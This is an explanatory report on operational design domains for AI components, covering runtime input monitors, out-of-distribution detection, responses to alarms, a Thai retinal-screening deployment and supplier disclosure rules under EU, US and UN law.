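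All three formats allow additional information, so a supplier could attach an ODD to a service description. A customer's software could use the ODD only if both sides had agreed on the attributes, units and measurement methods. Such agreement is harder without a shared taxonomy like the one car makers have.

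## Checking at runtime whether an input is in range

A runtime monitor has to compare each message with the ODD to keep unsuitable messages from reaching the component, because attaching the ODD to a service description does not block them. The monitor can take simple limits, such as a maximum length, directly from the declaration. If nobody has written the limits down, the supplier has to estimate a boundary from data.

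### Fields and the relations between them

The simplest monitor checks inputs against a schema, a list that gives each field's data type, its permitted values or range, and whether it may be empty. A program can draft a schema from the training data. If all the blood glucose values in that data are between 40 and 500 milligrams per decilitre, the monitor raises an alarm when a new hospital sends 5.5, measured in millimoles per litre. But a weight of 150 pounds passes in a field that expects kilograms, because some patients weigh 150 kilograms. Errors in the training data also weaken the check. A single mistyped glucose value of 5,000 would widen the range so much that it excluded very little.

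Despite these gaps, schema checks need few resources and catch common mistakes. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that teams should treat training and live data as important production assets, because input errors can cancel out any gain in speed or accuracy.

Checking each field against its own range also misses impossible combinations of ordinary values. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, 2020) addresses this with constraints on arithmetic expressions that combine several numerical fields. In hospital records, for example, the day of discharge minus the day of admission minus the length of stay should be close to zero. A record with admission on day 3, discharge on day 10 and a stay of 2 days gives 5, which violates the constraint even though each of the three numbers is normal.

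Fariha's method finds such expressions automatically and measures how far a new record departs from them. Its running time grows linearly with the number of records and cubically with the number of fields, so doubling the fields makes it take about eight times as long. Fariha reports that the constraints reliably identify records on which a model's output should not be trusted. But they apply only to numerical fields, and records from a very different population can still satisfy them. For example, stays at a children's hospital obey the same equation as stays at a hospital for adults.

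### A boundary around the recorded data

Recorded conditions may form clusters with gaps between them, and a range check accepts everything in the gaps. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead build the boundary from individual records. Each recorded condition that belongs to the ODD becomes an anchor xᵢ. A function called a kernel gives any new condition x an affinity to that anchor, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter and a kernel of width σᵢ,

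αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

The affinities to all N anchors combine into one figure:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) is at least as high as a chosen threshold.

Suppose two anchors, at 0 and 2, each have a width of 1. A point at 1 has an affinity of exp(−0.5) = 0.6065 to each anchor, so its combined affinity is 1 − 0.3935² = 0.845. A point at 4 has an affinity of 0.135 to the nearer anchor and almost none to the other, so its combined affinity is 0.136. A threshold of 0.5 admits the point at 1 and rejects the point at 4. If the second anchor were at 6 instead, the midpoint at 3 would have a combined affinity of 0.022. The monitor would reject it, although a range check from 0 to 6 would let it through.

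The method sets kernel widths from the distances between anchors. Anchors in crowded regions get wide kernels, which cover the small gaps between them, while isolated anchors get narrow ones so that a single stray record does not make a large region count as in range. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records first, because copies would distort both the distances and the affinities.

A supplier can also enter conditions that must stay outside the range. At each of these points, the method narrows whichever kernel contributes most to the affinity, and repeats until the affinity is low enough. In the example with anchors at 0 and 2, suppose 1 is a dangerous condition and its affinity may not exceed 0.3. If each step halves one kernel's σ², four steps reduce the affinity from 0.845 to 0.252.

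#### Calibrating the threshold

The threshold of 0.5 was arbitrary. To choose one from data, Christensen and colleagues hold out some in-range records that are not anchors and calculate their affinities. The supplier decides what share ε of in-range inputs the monitor may wrongly reject. With n held-out records, the threshold is the kth lowest affinity, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down.

With 99 records and a false-rejection limit of 10 per cent, the threshold is the tenth lowest affinity. A new record from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 per cent. This procedure, called split-conformal calibration, needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It limits false rejections but not the number of out-of-range inputs that get through. The integrator needs the monitor most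 when new records come from a different population, but the limit no longer applies in that case.

#### The aviation test

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to early versions of VCAS and HCAS, the parts of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X that handle vertical and horizontal separation. They already knew the ODD of each, so they could check the boundary against a million test points per system.

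| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known ODD | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Threshold for a 10% budget | 0.9923 | 0.9861 |
| Admitted points that were inside the known ODD | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points inside the known ODD that were admitted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The monitor almost never accepted a point from outside the ODD, but it rejected 41 per cent of the valid points for VCAS and 54 per cent for HCAS. These rates are consistent with the 10 per cent budget, which applies when conditions occur as often as they do in the records. Many of the test points came from parts of the ODD that the recorded aircraft never visited. Rejecting those points is defensible because the records contain no data there, but a pilot who entered those conditions would lose the system's help.

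In a separate VCAS experiment, the researchers removed all records with little vertical separation shortly before the closest approach, then tested whether each method's boundary excluded this region. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every anchor, wrongly admitted 54.7 per cent of test points from the region. The kernel method admitted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once the removed records were used as forbidden conditions.

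Other density methods did slightly better in several artificial tests. Christensen and colleagues prefer fixed formulas to a neural detector because a learned detector would need its own training, safety case and even ODD, a difficulty that the planned helicopter monitor also faces. Their threshold still needs calibration for each application. In one test with five parameters, a threshold of 0.5 admitted 86.4 per cent of the points outside the true region. They acknowledge that the boundary shows where records are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that aircraft often encountered would count as inside.

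### Changes across a batch

When the vision model discussed earlier moves from a site with 5 per cent night images to one with 50 per cent, every image is still of a familiar kind, so a monitor that checks images one at a time would not detect the change. The model nevertheless makes far more errors. A two-sample test instead compares a whole batch of recent inputs with a stored sample from the validated distribution and calculates how likely a difference that large would be by chance.

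The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common choice for a single number, such as an image's average brightness. It compares the share of inputs below each value in the two samples and takes the largest gap. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, a gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5 per cent level. The change to 50 per cent night images would produce a gap of about 0.45 if every night image were darker than every daylight image.

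An image consists of thousands of numbers, so a direct comparison is impractical. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested several ways of detecting shifts, varying the kind of change and the share of data affected. They got the best results by reducing each input to a few numbers with a pretrained classifier and then applying two-sample tests. Training another model to tell old inputs from new ones helped identify what had changed and whether the change was harmful.

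Batch tests give their result late and can overlook rare problems. If 1 per cent of inputs change, the true gap between the two distributions is at most 0.01, far too small to detect with samples of 1,000. With a million inputs in each sample, the limit of detection falls to about 0.002, but the test will also flag many harmless changes. Like any check of inputs alone, batch tests also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outputs if the distribution of inputs stays the same.

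### Scores from the model itself

A runtime monitor can use numbers that a classifier already calculates. The classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and turns these scores into probabilities with softmax, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares this method with several others, including the energy score, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

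Suppose a classifier gives three classes raw scores of 12, 10 and 10 for one photograph and 2, 0 and 0 for another. The highest probability is 0.79 for both, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy score is 12.2 for the first photograph and 2.2 for the second, so it also reflects the overall size of the scores, and low scores suggest an unfamiliar input.

Another method, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the network's internal features. It compares an input's feature vector h with the average μ for a class:

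d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here, Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together in the training data. A deviation counts for more in directions where the features usually vary little.

All these scores depend on what the network has learned to represent. If it doesn't represent a property, inputs that differ only in that property receive the same score. The network can also be wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, as Shen and colleagues' AI-text detector often was on new kinds of text. An alarm triggered by low confidence misses these errors.

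A monitor for text could flag inputs with high perplexity, the measure of predictability discussed earlier. But machine-written passages tend to have lower perplexity than human ones, so the monitor would be less likely to flag them than the human writing on which developers validated the component. It would also probably miss a diagnosis that an AI writer had invented, like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment, if the rest of the note were fluent and used ordinary medical terms.

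Aviation guidance from EASA distinguishes between monitoring a model's input, its output and its "situation representation", the model's internal representation of the scene. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor for this representation. Developers first identify the meaningful features that the model's position estimate relies on. If an image does not activate them, the system discards the estimate, even when the image looks normal and the model is confident. The monitor depends on developers identifying the right features.

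### The base-rate problem

When out-of-range inputs are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms, as with the infection test discussed earlier. For example, if 1 per cent of 10,000 inputs are out of range, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of the others will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Out of range | In range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
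| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 per cent, are correct. If the monitor flagged only 0.5 per cent of in-range inputs and still detected 90 of the 100 out-of-range inputs, about 65 per cent of alarms would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more out-of-range inputs.

The share of correct alarms also depends on the proportion of inputs at the site that are out of range. With the same monitor, it would be 67 per cent if 10 per cent of inputs were out of range. A supplier can therefore declare the detection and false-alarm rates, but the integrator has to estimate the share of correct alarms.

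*Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that increased the share of correct alarms by a factor of 2.1 on average in a case study at a large technology company. The same improvement would raise a 15 per cent share of correct alarms to about 32 per cent, so about two in three alarms would still be false.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

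A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would solve the base-rate problem, but it may be impossible to build. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study detectors whose training data contain no examples of the unknown classes, which could be almost anything. They use the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, is very likely to get close to the best possible result. They prove that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in several settings.

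Some out-of-range inputs can't be detected at runtime because the input doesn't contain the information needed to classify it. Suppose two parents send a clinic the same message, "Fever since yesterday, should I come in?", one about herself and the other about her child. If the operational design domain (ODD) is limited to adults, no analysis of the text can reveal which message is outside it.

Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. This standard is less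 useful to a supplier who must decide in advance how much data to collect.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should detect wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, which are only a proxy for errors. The proxy is also poorly defined. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9 per cent. There is no obvious step at which the photographs stop belonging to the original distribution.

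The researchers simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known source of each image, to test how much such a detector would help. They tested it with two types of network, three ordinary image collections and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, every answer the networks gave for them was necessarily wrong, and the detector caught these errors. It missed the networks' mistakes on familiar images, which in most cases made up more than 7 per cent of all errors. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened, pixelated or deliberately manipulated, the detector missed more errors and also discarded many correct answers.

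The base-rate example shows how large this gap can be. Suppose the component is wrong on half of the out-of-range inputs and on 5 per cent of the others, and that false alarms are unrelated to errors. It makes 545 errors, 50 on out-of-range inputs and 495 on the rest. The monitor flags only about 70 of these errors, or 13 per cent, although it detects 90 per cent of the out-of-range inputs.

Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to rate monitors by how many wrong outputs they reject and how many correct ones they let through. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same goal when studying how to choose thresholds. The goal affects which monitor looks best. A monitor that draws boxes around the features of the training data caught the most errors of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Leaving misclassified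 training images out of those boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no loss in precision.

This is the better way to rate a monitor, but the rating is also valid only for a limited range of inputs. Counting errors requires inputs with known answers, and a supplier's labelled test set cannot include conditions that nobody anticipated. A monitor that rejects 77 per cent of errors on blurred photographs may reject far fewer on photographs from a new camera. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs needs no labels from the new site, and from it the integrator at least learns that the supplier's evidence may not apply.

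### Responding to an alarm

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the system can refuse to answer, fall back on another method, refer the input to a person, or continue with a warning. Refusing is safe only if the rest of the system can work without an answer. Ariane 5 was lost because its navigation units shut down and the rest of the rocket could not work without them. In the base-rate example, refusing all 585 flagged inputs would prevent about 70 errors but also withhold about 515 correct answers.

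A fallback is usually less accurate or less convenient but works in more conditions. If the helicopter weight estimator marks its output as invalid, the crew can return to the usual, more cautious calculation. The fallback must still work in the conditions that caused the alarm. For example, a second camera model is little use in fog if fog is also outside its operating envelope.

If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, 585 alarms would take almost 20 hours, most of it spent on inputs that are in range. Too many alarms can also lead staff to abandon the system, as happened when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts. The person also needs evidence that the component lacks. A nurse gains little from rereading an ambiguous message, but can phone the patient who sent it.

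A component that issues a warning and continues still delivers its correct answers, but the warning helps only if the recipient acts on it. Christensen and colleagues suggest graded warning zones because affinity falls gradually as conditions move away from the anchors. A system could alert its operator at one affinity level and switch to a restricted mode at a lower one.

The best response depends on how much harm errors and refusals do. If 12 per cent of flagged answers are wrong, as in the base-rate example, refusing a flagged answer prevents 0.12 errors on average. Refusal is then worthwhile if an error does more than about eight times as much harm as a refusal. To make this comparison, the integrator has to count the harm a refusal does to people who needed the answer.

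#### Refusals in Thai eye clinics

A Google model used in Thailand to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, rejected poor-quality photographs. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) draws on observations of and interviews with nurses at 11 clinics that used the model. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review). Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists elsewhere and could wait ten weeks for results. The model was more than 90 per cent accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

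The system's developers had trained it on high-quality photographs. To protect its accuracy, they set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. But the nurses saw dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. It told patients whose photographs it rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses found this frustrating when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it.

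As its developers intended, the quality check kept the model from assessing photographs unlike those it was trained on. But the accuracy figure left out the patients who received no result, and they bore the burden of the refusals. The clinics could instead have sent rejected photographs to the specialists who used to read the clinics' photographs. That would have spared some patients the journey, although a photograph too dark for the model may also be too dark for a specialist. Google's team later considered letting nurses judge borderline cases themselves and adapting the model to imperfect photographs.

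*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later Thai study of 7,651 patients, had specialists review every photograph as a safety measure. Such review can catch errors on photographs that pass the quality check, but in routine use it would bring back the workload the model was meant to reduce. The study referred 31.5 per cent of patients to specialists, a total that includes referrals for signs of disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs.

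How often a system refuses depends on the site. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8 to 39 per cent for screening in Thailand. In an American study that The Hospitalist describes, photographs from nine primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. The eye clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. An integrator can measure the rejection rate in a short trial with local staff and equipment, and the trial doesn't require any diagnoses. Better lighting or training may cost less than handling the refusals.

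## What the law requires suppliers to disclose

A hospital cannot tell from an on-site trial which photographs the developers tested, so it has to ask the supplier, who may prefer not to say. Lawmakers have written disclosure requirements for AI systems in the European Union, health software in the United States, and automated vehicles.

| Rule | Who must inform whom | Applies from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
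| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Maker of a high-risk system informs the organisation that uses it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Supplier of a component or earlier system informs the maker of the high-risk system | Same dates | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model informs companies that build on it | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Same |
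| US HTI-1 rule | Developer of certified health software informs its users | End of 2024 | Loss of certification |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vehicle manufacturer informs the approval authority | Adopted in June 2026 | No approval |

### High-risk systems in the EU

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because of its use, such as triaging emergency patients (listed in Annex III), or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do (Annex I). The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

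Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions for use that state the accuracy it measured and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. But the provider has to give specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data, only "when appropriate". The same condition applies to results for particular groups of people. A provider could therefore argue that stating a file format and a maximum length is enough to specify the input.

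Article 25 covers the step before this, between the provider and its suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, they must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this requirement extends the rules beyond the operators of high-risk systems to the companies that supply them. But the article doesn't list what the agreement must contain. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

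Article 25 sets a more specific duty for cases where a company makes somebody else's AI system high-risk by changing its purpose. The original provider must then disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so a sentence in its terms of use may be enough to avoid the duty.

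The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It gives delays in technical standards as one reason. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could settle when input specifications are "appropriate", which the Act leaves open.

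The Omnibus also made breaches of the supplier duties in Article 25 punishable by the same fines that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets for breaches by providers. But it leaves many systems outside the rules for years, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Its provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing law on medical devices and other Annex I products gives equal protection. It can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including Articles 13 and 25.

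### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models already apply. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model's provider to give integrators enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. *Annex XII* sets the minimum, which includes the format and maximum size of inputs and, where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation. It does not list test results or the range of inputs the tests covered.

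Article 53 also obliges the provider to document how it tested the model and what it found, but only the AI Office and national authorities are entitled to request this record. Annex XII sets only a minimum for what integrators receive, so an integrator can still argue that it should get test results because nobody can understand a model's limitations without them.

Until a harmonised standard appears, providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its documentation form marks which entries are for integrators. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider that intentionally or negligently withholds required information risks the fines in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

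Since July 2026, integrators have been able to report such a provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, so a small firm may hesitate to complain about the supplier of the model its product depends on.

Providers of free and open-source models don't owe integrators this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 25 has a separate exemption for free and open-source tools and components, but it excludes general-purpose models. A firm that builds a high-risk system on a downloaded open model therefore still needs a written agreement with the model's supplier, who may not know the firm exists.

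### Automated vehicles

The AI Act leaves road vehicles and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws. In June 2026, a UN forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving, which *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes as the first global ones. One of them is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles with automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicles it covers include passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

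The rules make the ODD part of the manufacturer's case for approval. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises a draft of the companion regulation. Manufacturers must describe the system's geographic limits, road types and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. They must also monitor vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events, which can show the authority that a declared limit was wrong. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, from the UN's GlobalAutoRegs, explains the ODD provisions with examples.

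An ODD description of this kind is more useful to an integrator than the contents of Annex XII, but the vehicle's manufacturer provides it for the complete driving system. A manufacturer that buys a pedestrian detector from another company still has to obtain that component's limits by contract. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer also needs a safety case for approval, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

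### Health software in the United States

The US Department of Health and Human Services runs a certification programme for health software through its office for health information technology, ONC. The programme is voluntary, but more than 96 per cent of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. ONC's HTI-1 rule added a disclosure requirement for software that makes predictions or recommendations for patients. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2023) gives the end of 2024 as the deadline.

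A developer that supplies such a tool as part of certified software must provide "source attributes". *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists some of them: intended use, target patients and users, known risks, the nature of the training data and inputs, and how the tool was validated externally. Together, these come closer to an operating envelope than the Annex XII minimum does.

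In December 2025, the department proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove these "model card" requirements completely, according to ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Comments closed in February 2026. The removal would take effect when the department publishes the final rule, and the requirements still apply until then. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers to keep what they have built until the rule is final.

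The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance of January 2025, it recommended that labels describe a model's inputs, data, performance and limitations, but manufacturers do not have to follow FDA guidance. A 2022 law also allows predetermined change control plans, in which manufacturers describe future changes to a device and how they will test them. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device's accuracy may then differ from what a hospital measured before the update.

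### A triage tool from model to hospital

Suppose a European software firm rents a general language model and instructs it to rank the messages patients send to an emergency department. The firm tests the tool on its own collection of messages and sells it to a hospital. Adapting the model makes the firm the model's legal provider only in certain cases, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. But the firm is the provider of the triage tool, which is high-risk because of its use. The table shows what each party must disclose once the high-risk duties apply.

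| Fact | Model provider to firm | Firm to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input the software accepts | Required | When appropriate |
| Type and origin of test data | Required where applicable | When appropriate |
| Accuracy on emergency messages | Not listed | Required |
| Lower accuracy in Spanish | Not listed | Required if known and foreseeable |
| Effect of AI rephrasing | Not listed | Required if known and foreseeable |
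| Share of urgent messages in the test | Not listed | When appropriate |
| New version of the model | Updated documentation | Only changes planned at the first assessment |

If the model's provider has tested it thoroughly in Spanish, the AI Office can obtain the results, but the firm has to argue that it needs them, either to understand the model's limitations or for the written agreement under Article 25. The firm can also test Spanish messages itself, and it must tell the hospital if it finds that the tool misses urgent messages more often in Spanish. It has no such figure to report if it never separates its results by language. The hospital could object that the weakness was foreseeable, but the Act doesn't say how much testing a provider must do to find such weaknesses.

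The firm also needs information from the hospital about the hospital's own messages. Under Article 26 of the Act, a deployer must make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. But none of the articles discussed here obliges the hospital to tell the firm, before buying the system, that 40 per cent of its messages are in Spanish or that its app offers to rephrase them. After the Ariane 5 failure, the Inquiry Board asked for both the equipment's limits and the flight conditions, whereas the AI Act mainly regulates information about the system's limits.

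In some cases, none of these duties apply. If the tool sorts routine messages at an ordinary clinic and is not part of a product that needs outside assessment, it is probably not high-risk, in which case Articles 13 and 25(4) do not apply. If the firm built the tool on an exempt open model, the model's provider does not have to give the firm documentation either. The clinic then depends on what it can obtain by contract.

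In the United States, a hospital receives a tool's source attributes if a developer supplies the tool as part of certified record software, for as long as HTI-1 remains in force, but not if the hospital buys it separately from a firm with no certified product. In both cases, the rule doesn't cover what the model's provider discloses to the firm that supplies the tool.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

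Suppliers often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. EU law protects trade secrets in the documentation for integrators (Article 53) and when one company takes over another's system (Article 25). Yet the minimum list in Annex XII includes the origin of the data and how the provider selected them, which competitors could imitate. It omits the languages and input lengths the provider tested, which reveal little about how the model works. A list of weaknesses can be sensitive, for example if it helps criminals evade a fraud detector, but the supplier can give it to integrators in confidence.

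A better objection is that disclosure takes work. The best-known estimate, reported in BHM's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Deregulate Health IT*, is that HTI-5 would save developers 1.4 million hours of compliance work. That estimate covers the whole proposal, which removes 34 of 60 certification criteria, and does not separate out the model cards. How much work disclosure takes depends on whether the supplier already has the information. Writing up existing results is quick, as Liang and colleagues' experiment showed, but new tests in Spanish would take nurses days.

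The US government mainly argues that the disclosures have not proved useful. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, it cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and its policy of deregulation. The requirement had applied for only a year when the government made this argument, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that disclosure does not work. It is still a fair challenge to supporters, who would need to show that the disclosures changed how hospitals chose or used their tools.

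Disclosure can also give false assurance. A hospital may take a completed form as proof that a model will work there, when only a local test can show that. The EU's wording increases this danger because it lets a provider comply while saying very little about inputs. Stricter requirements, such as a compulsory list of untested conditions, would reduce the danger.

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that some facts are almost impossible to recover from outside. An integrator can measure accuracy on its own messages, but the finished model contains no record of which inputs the supplier removed before testing. The European Commission's *Recital 101* similarly justifies the EU's duties on general-purpose models by explaining that companies building on these models need to understand them well, both to integrate them and to meet their own legal obligations.

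Without a legal duty, disclosure depends on the buyer's bargaining power. According to BHM, withdrawing the US requirement will shift accountability for safe use to the organisations that deploy the tools. Large hospital groups can still make disclosure a condition of purchase, but small rural hospitals have little influence over suppliers and too few cases to find a model's limits quickly on their own.
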